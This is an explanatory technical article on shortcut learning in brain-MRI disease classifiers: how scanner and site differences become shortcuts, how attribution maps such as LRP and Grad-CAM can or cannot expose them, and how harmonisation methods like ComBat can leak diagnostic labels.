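# Shortcut learning in clinical brain imaging models, and whether faithful explanations can expose it

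## What a brain-scan classifier learns and what an explanation says about it

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model reaches the right answer using the wrong evidence. In clinical brain imaging, the model is usually a neural network that sorts scans into patients and healthy controls. If the patients in its training data were scanned on a different scanner from the controls, were older, or moved more during the scan, the network can score well by detecting those differences instead of the disease. It will then fail at a hospital where those differences are absent. Researchers often propose to catch the fault with an attribution map, an image that scores each point of the scan by its contribution to the network's output. How much the map helps depends on what the network relies on and, separately, on whether the map shows this correctly.

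### From scan to diagnosis

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) places the head in a strong magnetic field, disturbs the hydrogen nuclei in its water and fat with radio pulses, and records the signal they give off as they settle. Tissues differ in how long their nuclei take to realign with the field, a time called T1, and a T1-weighted scan shows those differences as brightness. White matter, the brain's wiring, looks light, grey matter looks darker, and the fluid in and around the brain looks nearly black. The result is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, or voxels, often about a millimetre on a side, each with one brightness value. These values have no fixed unit, so the same head gives somewhat different numbers on a different scanner or with different settings.

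The scan shows anatomy well, and some diseases change anatomy. For Alzheimer's disease, *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) lists shrinkage of the hippocampus (a structure deep in the temporal lobe that memory depends on), thinning of the cortex, and enlargement of the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers inside the brain. The people who build a classifier want it to detect signs like these.

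Brain-scan classifiers are usually convolutional neural networks. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one, trained on 969 T1-weighted scans of 193 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 151 controls from various sites of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort. The network's basic part is a filter, a 3 × 3 × 3 block of weights. The network multiplies these weights by the 27 values beneath them and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole head to produce a new grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The network has four successive layers of these filters, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 filters. After each layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so later filters draw on progressively larger regions.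 Two final layers combine the results into a score for "control" and a score for "Alzheimer's".

To train the network, the computer runs a batch of scans through it, compares the scores with the true diagnoses, calculates which small shift in each weight would reduce the error, applies the shifts and moves to the next batch. Böhle and colleagues stopped when accuracy on a small validation set had not improved for eight rounds. On 172 scans of 30 patients and 30 controls whose scans were not used in training, the network was right 87.96% of the time. That is within the typical range of 76% to 91% that *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) reported for studies it found free of contamination between training and test data.

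The labels identify which people are ill, but not where the illness appears in the image. Nothing in this procedure directs the classifier to the hippocampus, so it can reduce its error by using any pattern that correlates with the label.

### Why a random test set cannot reveal a shortcut

To check that a network has not merely memorised its training scans, researchers set some people aside at random, train the network on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the people they set aside. A network that uses a shortcut still does well on this test, because a random split puts the same accidental patterns in both the training and test sets.

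Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate shortcut learning with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape, location or size (the moons were smaller) all fit the training images and a random test set, so the test score can't be used to distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real pneumonia detector for chest X-rays whose accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. It identified the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia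 was there to make its predictions.

Shortcut learning is easy to confuse with data leakage, in which scans or slices of the same person appear in both the training and the test set. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* found leakage potentially present in half of 32 studies. With a simulated leak, a network got a perfect validation score but only 0.75 on a clean test set. Splitting the data by person, as Böhle and colleagues did, prevents leakage, but it doesn't remove a shortcut, because a new person's scan from scanner A still resembles the other scans from scanner A.

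Testing on data from another source, where the accidental patterns differ, does help. Such tests are uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images of all kinds, and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

### A worked example with two scanners

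Suppose a study has 500 patients and 500 controls. Scanner A scanned 400 of the patients and 100 of the controls, and scanner B scanned the rest. The imbalance was unplanned; perhaps scanner A is in a memory clinic and scanner B is in a centre that recruits volunteers. Suppose also that the scans contain one real anatomical cue, a visibly shrunken hippocampus. On both scanners, 75% of patients and 25% of controls show it, so using it alone would classify 75% of people correctly.

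A rule that ignores the brain and calls everyone from scanner A a patient is right for 400 patients and 400 controls, which is 80%. A rule that uses only the hippocampus gets 75%. A network with access to both cues cannot do better than the scanner rule alone, at least in its yes-or-no answers.

This follows from the likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more often a finding occurs in patients than in controls. Scanner A was used for 80% of patients and 20% of controls, so its ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of disease; scanner B's is 4 to 1 against. The ratio for a shrunken hippocampus is 3 to 1 in favour, and for a normal one 3 to 1 against. Since the groups are equal in size and the cues are independent within each group, the odds of disease are the product of the scanner and hippocampus ratios.

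| Scanner | Hippocampus | Patients | Controls | Odds of disease | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shrunken | 300 | 25 | 12 to 1 | patient |
| A | normal | 100 | 75 | 4 to 3 | patient |
| B | shrunken | 75 | 100 | 3 to 4 | control |
| B | normal | 25 | 300 | 1 to 12 | control |

In the two middle rows the cues conflict, and the scanner outweighs anatomy 4 to 3 in both. The best possible rule therefore gives the same answers as the scanner alone, and adding anatomy leaves accuracy at 80%. On a random test set drawn from the same 1,000 people, accuracy will again be 80%, apart from chance variation, and the scanner rule will score higher than the anatomical one.

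The rule would do no better than chance at a hospital where scanner and disease are unrelated. If each scanner there had imaged 250 patients and 250 controls, the rule would call everyone on scanner A a patient and everyone on scanner B a control, and would be right for half the people on each. Its accuracy would be 50%, compared with 75% using the hippocampus.

The outcome turns on a small margin. Had scanner A taken 350 patients and 150 controls, its ratio would have been 7 to 3, weaker than 3 to 1, and anatomy would have won every conflict. The disease and the brains would be the same in both studies. Only the recruitment differs, and it flips the rule completely. (Real anatomy is less tidy than a yes-or-no cue. A hippocampus so shrunken that it counts 10 to 1 for disease would outvote scanner B, so a real network would usually make some decisions on anatomy and others on the scanner.)

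### Shortcuts, confounds, and cues that a model encodes or uses

The link between scanner and diagnosis in this example is a *spurious correlation*, an association between a cue and the label that holds in one dataset because of how researchers collected it. The correlation exists in the data whether or not a model uses it. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and that the model uses, even though it is not the disease signal the model's builders meant it to learn. A *confound* is a variable, such as site, age or sex, that is associated with both the image and the diagnosis and so can produce a spurious correlation. Here the confound is the hospital, which determines both the scanner and the mix of people scanned.

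*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction between data and model, but applies "spurious" more widely, to any correlation with the label that is irrelevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations come from sampling, as with the two scanners. Others exist in the world. Waterbirds do live near water, for example, but a bird classifier can still go wrong by learning the background. Fairer recruitment can therefore break the link between scanner and disease, but not the one between old age and dementia. The paper uses "confounder" only in its strict causal sense, a common cause of two things, which is narrower than the everyday usage in imaging.

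A network can learn a shortcut even when the scan shows real anatomy, partly because training rewards only low error. A spurious cue with less noise than the real one predicts the label better, for example with 80% accuracy rather than 75%. Networks also tend to learn easy patterns before hard ones. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, very large networks can memorise the few training cases in which the shortcut fails, and never learn the relevant features properly.

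A cue is *encoded* if someone can read it from the image or from the model's internal features, and *used* if changing it changes the prediction. A common error is to infer that a cue is used because it is encoded. If a program can name the site from a scan, that shows only that the scan encodes site. In the version of the example with 350 and 150, every scan still encodes its scanner perfectly, but switching the scanner would not change any diagnosis.

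To show that a model uses particular information, a researcher has to intervene. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks to predict a measurement of a single brain region and then removed that region from the images. Predictive accuracy dropped to almost nothing, so the predictions depended on that region. Researchers can also intervene inside a network. The ShorT method alters how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age and checks whether performance and fairness change as a result.

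A classifier's prediction can also mean either its score or its diagnosis, and attribution maps explain the score. In the 400-and-100 study, a patient scanned on scanner A has a 92% probability of disease (12 to 1) with a shrunken hippocampus and a 57% probability (4 to 3) with a normal one. The anatomy changes the score considerably, but the diagnosis is disease in both cases.

### How five attribution methods work

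A network gives scan x a score S(x) for "patient", and xᵢ is the brightness of voxel i. An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, assigns a number to every voxel, so it has the same shape as the scan and software can lay it over the anatomy in colour. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) surveys about 409 neuroimaging studies that applied explanation methods such as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Grad-CAM.

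The plain gradient is the oldest of these and the easiest to state. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the network near the scan by a linear function and take the size of each coefficient:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A large value means that a slight change in brightness at voxel i would move the score a lot. This measures sensitivity, and it can miss a voxel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

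Gradients also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slope of the score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances and carries little meaning at any single point. Their remedy is to make n copies of the scan, add fresh random noise ε to each, compute the gradient every time and average:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

They judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best on their photographs, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference.

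Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with the flat-function problem. It starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for "no information", often plain black, fades it gradually into the real scan, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. However, they depend on the choice of baseline. A voxel whose brightness equals the baseline always scores zero. This is a problem if the baseline is black and enlarged ventricles are a sign of the disease, because ventricles are among the darkest parts of a T1-weighted scan.

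Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) avoids gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the final score as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back through the network, layer by layer, without gain or loss. Each unit k passes its relevance Rₖ to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

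Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If k has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The formula fails when the contributions sum to zero, so practical versions modify it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy. Böhle and colleagues chose a rule that passes back only positive contributions. They argue that LRP shows the evidence for Alzheimer's disease in this patient, whereas a gradient shows which change in the voxels would alter the output most.

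Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at the last convolutional layer. Each filter k there has produced a small grid Aᵏ of activity. The method averages the gradient of the score over all Z positions of that grid to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ, and the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

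The software then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the scan. A network like that of Böhle and colleagues pools by factors of 2, 3 and 2 before its last convolutional layer. If each pooling step moves by its own width, as is usual, one cell of the coarse grid covers about 12 millimetres of brain, roughly the width of a hippocampus.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

These methods can disagree about the same network and the same scan. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against trusting an explanation because it looks right. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model relies on, which may not be biology. It is *plausible* if it looks right to an expert, whether or not the model works that way. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because a person who could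 tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies, but the table treats it as a yes or no for clarity.

| | Model uses biology | Model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Map is faithful | Scores gather on tissue that the disease damages, such as the hippocampus. The map looks right and is right. | Scores gather wherever the cue sits: on the skull, at the image border, or thinly over the whole head if the scanner alters overall contrast. The map often looks odd, and the oddness is real. |
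| Map is not faithful | Scores stray to edges or to irrelevant tissue. An observer suspects a shortcut that the model does not use. | Anything can appear. At worst the scores settle on the hippocampus, and an expert approves a model that depends on the scanner. |

Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on explanations. Their example is a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending and takes its explanation for the model's real reasoning. A neurologist looking at an explanation map that neatly highlights the hippocampus is in much the same position.

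An observer who has only the heatmap cannot tell whether the classifier relies on a shortcut or the mapping method is wrong. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) studied T1-weighted images of 128 people with Alzheimer's disease and 290 controls, and their heatmaps marked features outside the brain as crucial to the classifier's decisions. The heatmaps suggest a shortcut, but a sound classifier would produce similar ones if the mapping method, a close relative of LRP, wrongly assigned relevance to the skull. Siegel and colleagues describe the same ambiguity inside the brain. A network can estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, so a map that highlights the ventricles may accurately show that the network used them, or it may be an error.

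The columns are also less distinct for mixed models. When the ideal two-scanner classifier's score is written as log odds, the contributions of the scanner and the hippocampus add. For a patient on scanner A with a shrunken hippocampus, the scanner contributes 1.39 and the hippocampus 1.10. A faithful map with a neutral baseline would give the hippocampus 44% of the total, even though the classifier's diagnoses never depend on it.

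Checking the map against the model is difficult. A researcher can erase the highlighted voxels and see whether the model's score falls, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, so they turned to axioms. Rahman and colleagues add that the usual quality metrics for explanations often fail to check whether the model relies on spurious associations. To place a map in the table, a researcher therefore has to establish one side of it by other means. They can build a task whose only signal lies in a known region, so that any importance the map assigns outside that region is the method's error, or they can alter the suspected cue in realistic images and see whether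 the prediction changes.

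## How scanner and site differences become shortcuts

Hospitals use different equipment and recruit different people, so their brain scans differ in ways that do not come from disease. These differences are called site effects. A model can use them as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image and the proportion of people scanned who have the disease varies between hospitals. Pooled brain-imaging collections often meet both conditions.

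### What the equipment does to an image

Most clinical MRI scanners work at 1.5 or 3 tesla, the unit of magnetic field strength. At 3 tesla, hydrogen nuclei give off a stronger signal, so the image is less grainy. The nuclei also take longer to realign with the field. T1-weighted scans turn differences in realignment time into differences in brightness, so the contrast between grey and white matter depends on field strength. Contrast also depends on the sequence, the programme of radio pulses and pauses. A shorter pause between pulses gives every tissue less time to realign, and some tissues lose more signal than others.

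The receiving coil, a set of antennas around the head, picks up the nearest tissue most strongly, so brightness varies gradually across the image in a pattern that depends on the coil's design. Geometry also varies between scanners. A scanner locates each signal by adding magnetic gradients that should change evenly across the head but never quite do. Manufacturers correct the resulting error in different ways, so the same brain can look slightly stretched on one machine and slightly squeezed on another.

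Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, notes that equipment differences affect measurements of cortical thickness, which matter for diagnosis because a thin cortex is one of the signs of Alzheimer's disease. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* that buying identical machines does not remove all site differences, because room temperature and electromagnetic noise still vary.

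Scanner differences can become a shortcut to the diagnosis when sites recruit different proportions of patients and controls. ADHD-200 is a collection of functional MRI scans, which record changes in blood oxygen over time, from children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In the version used in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026), all 89 children from Pittsburgh and all 59 from Washington University were controls, while 116 of the 214 from New York University had the disorder. A network that recognises Pittsburgh scans can therefore label them all "control" without error. FBIRN, a schizophrenia collection in the same study, has scanner differences that are just as real, but they help very little in predicting the diagnosis because most of its seven sites have nearly equal numbers of patients and controls.

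### Telling 41 sites apart

In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) examined how much site information a network can pick up from brain scans. They pooled 1,880 T1-weighted scans from 41 sites in 12 studies, 867 from people with Parkinson's disease and 1,013 from healthy people. They removed the skull from each image, corrected gradual variations in brightness and aligned the brains to a standard atlas. They then trained a convolutional network to identify the site, using 80% of each site's scans for training and 20% for testing.

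One network received the scans in that form. Another received them after histogram matching, a simple kind of harmonisation that adjusts a scan's brightness values so that their distribution resembles a reference image's. A third received log-Jacobian maps, which contain no brightness values. To make them, the team warped each brain onto the atlas and recorded the logarithm of the local change in volume at every voxel. Zero means no change, a negative value means a loss of volume and a positive value means a gain.

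| Input | Sites named correctly | Among patients | Among healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted scan | 85% | 75% | 93% |
| T1-weighted scan after histogram matching | 85% | 77% | 92% |
| Log-Jacobian map | 54% | 32% | 74% |

Picking one of the 41 sites at random would be right 2.4% of the time, though always naming the largest would do better because the sites differ in size. As a control, the team randomly assigned all the scans to ten artificial sites of 188 scans each and trained the networks again. Accuracy was then about 10%, which is chance for ten sites. The networks can't recognise arbitrary groups of people, so they must have found something that scans from the same real site share.

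Histogram matching made no difference because it applies one adjustment to the whole image, so it cannot undo a coil's drift, which brightens one region and darkens another. The 54% is harder to interpret. It may reflect warping errors that depend on the scanner, but the sites also scanned different people, and a site with older volunteers will have larger ventricles in its maps whatever its equipment. Souza and colleagues could not separate these two explanations. Their SmoothGrad maps for the log-Jacobian network highlighted the ventricles and the folds of the cortex, where ageing shows most. Anyone who saw such a map without knowing the task could easily mistake it for one from a good dementia classifier.

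Matching participants for age and sex helps rule out those differences as the reason a classifier can tell two studies apart. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) matched 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, in this way. Even after careful preprocessing, a classifier could tell which study a scan came from with very high accuracy. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020) pooled 35,320 scans from 17 studies and, according to Rahbar, assigned them to the right study 71.5% of the time.

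All of these networks were trained to identify the site. Souza and colleagues write that they did not show that a disease classifier uses the same information as their site classifiers.

### A Parkinson's classifier that reveals the site

A year later, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues from the same group asked whether a disease classifier trained on these 1,880 scans is a "secret site classifier". They trained a network of the same type on 1,478 of the scans, this time to separate patients from healthy people. It classified 74% of the other 402 scans correctly. It recognised 85% of the patients but only 64% of the healthy people.

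The team then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a new layer trained to predict the site or the scanner model. The new layer could only compute weighted sums of the existing features. It identified the correct site out of 41 for 71% of the test scans and the correct scanner out of 19 for 79%. A third version identified the person's sex. The original network had not been given any of this information.

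The proportion of patients differed sharply between sites, and one large contributor, OASIS, supplied only healthy people. To see whether this affected the diagnoses, the team ran a mediation analysis, which splits the association between the true and predicted diagnosis into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. The third variable represented how often Parkinson's disease occurred at the site, or on the scanner, that the new layer had predicted. For site, the part that ran through this variable was 1.50 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.00) and the other part was 1.49. For scanner, the figures were 0.73 and 2.00. Taken at face value, these results mean that about half of the classifier's apparent skill came through the site.

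That is stronger evidence than showing that the network encodes the site, because it ties the site to the network's predictions, but it is still a correlation. Sites differed in the stage of disease as well as in the number of patients. One study in the pool recruited newly diagnosed people, and another recruited people at all stages. If the sites with many patients also had the sicker ones, a classifier that used only anatomy would label more of their scans "Parkinson's", and the analysis would attribute this to the site. The mediator also comes from the same internal features as the diagnosis, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other.

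Interpreting the 71% requires the same test on an untrained network, which the study did not run. Rahbar ran that comparison on other models, using T1-weighted scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE, a collection of autism data. Scores ranged from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Features from a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans predicted the site with a score of 0.95, and features from an identical network with random weights scored 0.96. The scans alone, shrunk to 12 voxels on a side and not passed through any network, scored 0.95. No clinical or demographic attribute scored above 0.41 at any depth of the networks. Rahbar kept preprocessing to a minimum, so head position and the skull may have helped identify the site. Even so, a network's features can evidently carry site information just because the scan contains it, so the 71% need not be a result of training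 on Parkinson's disease.

### Testing whether a classifier uses the site

To find out whether a classifier uses the site, a researcher has to use data in which site and diagnosis are unrelated, or scan the same person on different scanners.

Leave-one-site-out evaluation tests whether a classifier depends on site. The researcher trains a classifier on data from every hospital but one, tests it on the hospital left out, and repeats this for each hospital. A classifier that depends on site should do worse at the held-out hospital, because it has had no chance to learn how common the disease is there. The test can miss a shortcut that several hospitals share. If most patients in the collection were scanned on one manufacturer's machines, the shortcut will still work at a held-out hospital with the same make of scanner and the same imbalance. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the classifier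 used a shortcut, since features can fail at a new hospital for other reasons.

Balanced resampling keeps the same hospitals but changes who is in the sample. Nieto and colleagues did this with cortical thickness measurements from two sites in ADNI, the Alzheimer's cohort. In one sample, the first site supplied 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls, and the second site supplied the reverse. In the other sample, each site supplied equal numbers of patients and controls. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.81 in the unbalanced sample and 0.71 in the balanced one. The balanced sample was larger, with 366 people against 220, so a shortage of data does not explain its lower AUC. However, the two samples did not contain all the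 same people, which may explain part of the difference. The classifier also did not fully exploit the site differences, since a rule based only on site would have been right for 200 of the 220 people in the unbalanced sample.

Tao and colleagues instead tested what happens when site fully determines diagnosis. They took features from SwiFT, a large pretrained model for functional MRI, and trained simple classifiers on them using children from two ADHD-200 sites, Beijing and KKI. The classifier diagnosed 77% of the children correctly within Beijing, 72% within KKI, and 61% with both sites pooled. These results are poor, because about 73% of the children were controls and always answering "control" would have done about as well or better. When the team kept only the controls from Beijing and only the patients from KKI, accuracy rose to 100%. It was also 100% with the sites swapped, and when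 the classifier had to tell the two sites' healthy children apart. The features contained hardly any usable information about ADHD, but a study designed this way would have reported perfect diagnostic accuracy.

The most direct test is to scan the same person on two machines. If the diagnosis changes by more than it does between two scans on one machine, the classifier must be using something that the scanner altered, because the brain is the same. Such "travelling subjects" are expensive and therefore few. According to Rahbar, Yamashita and colleagues used them in 2019 to separate the site effects in functional MRI due to equipment from those due to recruitment, and found each comparable in size to the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study. In a 2026 study by Navarro-González and colleagues, 20 people were scanned on eight machines. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) report in *Dataset-Specific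 Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* that models trained with anatomical measurements or age as labels gave stable features across the machines, while models trained on unlabelled scans did not. That study measured the models' features. Showing that a diagnosis depends on the scanner requires following the change through to the classifier's output.

### ComBat, and why it cannot always separate site from disease

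If site is the trouble, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Harmonisation methods attempt this, and the most widely used is ComBat, which began as a correction for batches of genetic measurements. It usually works on measurements taken from the scan, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and not on the image. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* gives the model for person j at site i and feature v:

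yᵢⱼᵥ = αᵥ + xᵢⱼβᵥ + γᵢᵥ + δᵢᵥeᵢⱼᵥ

Here αᵥ is the feature's overall level. The covariates xᵢⱼ, such as age and sex, are the differences between people that the researcher wants to keep, and βᵥ is their effect. The site adds a shift γᵢᵥ and stretches the remaining variation eᵢⱼᵥ by a scale δᵢᵥ. ComBat estimates all of these, removes the shift and the scale, and puts the rest back:

harmonised yᵢⱼᵥ = (yᵢⱼᵥ − αᵥ − xᵢⱼβᵥ − γᵢᵥ) / δᵢᵥ + αᵥ + xᵢⱼβᵥ

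Suppose the typical hippocampus measures 3.5 cm³, a patient's age lowers the expected value by 0.2, and the scanner reads 0.3 too high with a spread 1.5 times too wide. The predicted measurement at that site is then 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.6 cm³, and a measurement of 3.0 is 0.6 below that. Dividing by 1.5 to correct the spread reduces this difference to 0.4, so the harmonised volume is 3.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 2.9 cm³. Estimates of shift and scale are unreliable when a site has few people, so ComBat pools information across features to stabilise them.

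Now let hospital A scan only patients and hospital B only controls. Write d for the effect of the disease on the feature. The average at A is α + d + γ_A and the average at B is α + γ_B, so the difference between them is

d + γ_A − γ_B

If all the patients are scanned at site A and all the controls at site B, the data show only the combined effect of disease and scanner. Suppose the patients' hippocampi average 0.5 cm³ less. The disease may account for all of it, scanner A may read 0.5 cm³ too low, or the disease could take away 0.8 cm³ while scanner A reads 0.3 cm³ too high. These explanations fit the data equally well, and adding more patients at A or more controls at B would not help. In matrix terms, the column for diagnosis duplicates the column for site, so the equations have no unique solution. Nieto and colleagues had to leave a few people with the rarer diagnosis at each site so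 that the calculation would not fail.

A researcher can avoid the singular equations by leaving diagnosis out of the covariates, but ComBat then treats the whole difference between the hospitals as a site effect and removes it, including any difference due to disease. When both sites have patients and controls but in different proportions, it removes part of the disease effect. For example, if one site has 100 patients and 10 controls and the other has the reverse, subtracting each site's average removes about two thirds of the mean difference between patients and controls. In the two-scanner example with 400 and 100 patients, the loss would be 36%.

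The model also uses a single slope β, which assumes that age, for example, has the same effect on a measurement at every site. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), which deals with scans of water movement in brain tissue, finds that this assumption is often false and leads to a faulty correction.

### Harmonisation that leaks the answer

Researchers usually keep the disease signal by including the diagnosis among the covariates. *Disrupted Brain Hierarchical Organization in Alzheimer's Disease Progression*, for example, used ComBat with age, gender and diagnosis preserved. This is legitimate for comparing groups whose diagnoses are known, but it is a problem for a classifier because the formula needs the covariates xᵢⱼ, including diagnosis, for every scan it corrects, and a new patient's diagnosis is what the classifier has to predict.

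The diagnosis leaks into the harmonised value through terms that add up to (1 − 1/δ) × d, where δ is the site's scale and d is the modelled effect of the diagnosis. These terms vanish if the scale is exactly 1. With a scale of 1.5 and a disease effect of −0.6 cm³, the same test scan comes out 0.2 cm³ smaller when its label is "patient" than when it is "control". The classifier then uses label information that the harmonisation added. Fitting ComBat to the whole dataset before splitting it causes a second leak, because the test scans then help to set the correction.

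Nieto and colleagues compared these practices using a version of ComBat that allows nonlinear age effects. They used the ADNI task and a second task, predicting healthy people's ages from their scans. In the unbalanced version of the age task, four datasets each covered a different age range, and in the balanced version, three datasets covered the same range.

| Treatment of the data | Dementia or impairment, AUC: lopsided | balanced | Age, mean error in years: lopsided | balanced |
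|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.81 | 0.71 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| ComBat, target not kept | 0.64 | 0.71 | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| ComBat, target kept, using the true test labels | 0.84 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| ComBat, target kept, fitted before the split | 0.84 | 0.71 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

When ComBat harmonisation did not include the target as a covariate, it removed so much of the age signal that the model predicted the average age for everyone. When it did include the target, predictions appeared to improve on those from the raw data, but only in samples where the target was associated with site. In the balanced samples, where a real reduction in scanner noise should have improved predictions, harmonisation made almost no difference.

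The team's remedy, PrettYharmonize, harmonises each test scan once for every possible diagnosis, as if that diagnosis were true, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. It doesn't use the true test labels. On simulated data that contained a site effect and no disease, an ordinary classifier scored 75% to 83%, while PrettYharmonize scored 52% to 59%, close to the 50% expected when there is no disease to detect. Its score of 0.84 on the imbalanced ADNI sample is less informative, because the test scans came from the same two sites with the same imbalance, so a method could score well either by removing the scanner's influence or by using it.

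### Site effects in foundation models

A foundation model is a network trained on a very large collection of scans so that others can reuse its features for many tasks. The results from 2026 mostly suggest that training on scans from many scanners does not teach such a model to ignore scanner differences.

Tao and colleagues examined SwiFT and BrainLM, another model for functional MRI. On ADHD-200, a linear classifier using BrainLM's features identified which of nine sites a scan came from with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy for diagnosis was 67%, compared with the 64% it would have got by labelling every child a control. After harmonisation with ComBat, its accuracy for site fell to 29%, about what it would have got by always naming the largest site. But a nonlinear classifier still identified the site with 64% accuracy. ComBat corrects the average and spread of each feature separately, so information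 about the site evidently remains in how the features combine, which a check with only a linear classifier would have missed.

Stronger methods of removing site information may also remove biological information, because the two can share features. Rahbar tested this on segmentation, the task of outlining brain structures, using iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear classifier to identify the site, deletes the directions in feature space that the classifier used, and repeats. Rahbar applied it at all five stages of a pretrained network and measured the Dice overlap between the network's outlines and reference outlines from an automatic tool, where 1 is a perfect match. At sites outside the training data, the overlap fell from 0.84 to 0.18 overall and from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus. Deleting the same number of random directions left the overall figure at 0.83.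 So the directions that identify the site also carry information about anatomy. Applying the method only at the last stage, however, had no effect.

Luu and Tuchinov question whether site information causes these models to fail on new data. They applied eight methods of turning a scan into features, including four foundation models, to 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. They then used a linear classifier to identify the type of MRI sequence, an easy property that every dataset records. When tested within a single dataset, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average over the sequence types) of 0.84 to 0.97. When trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth, it scored only 0.44 to 0.55 with six of the eight sets of features.

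The source dataset could also be predicted from every set of features, with an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95 against 0.06 for chance. Yet 3DINO's features, which identified the dataset most clearly, also transferred best, at 0.72. Luu and Tuchinov attribute the failure to transfer to the direction in which features change between sequences. Going from a T1 scan to a T2 scan moves the features in different directions in different datasets, so a boundary drawn for one dataset is wrong for another. This also explains why attempts to remove dataset information failed. They tried four removal methods on all eight sets of features, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved transfer. Some nearly erased the dataset's identity, but this also erased information about the sequence.

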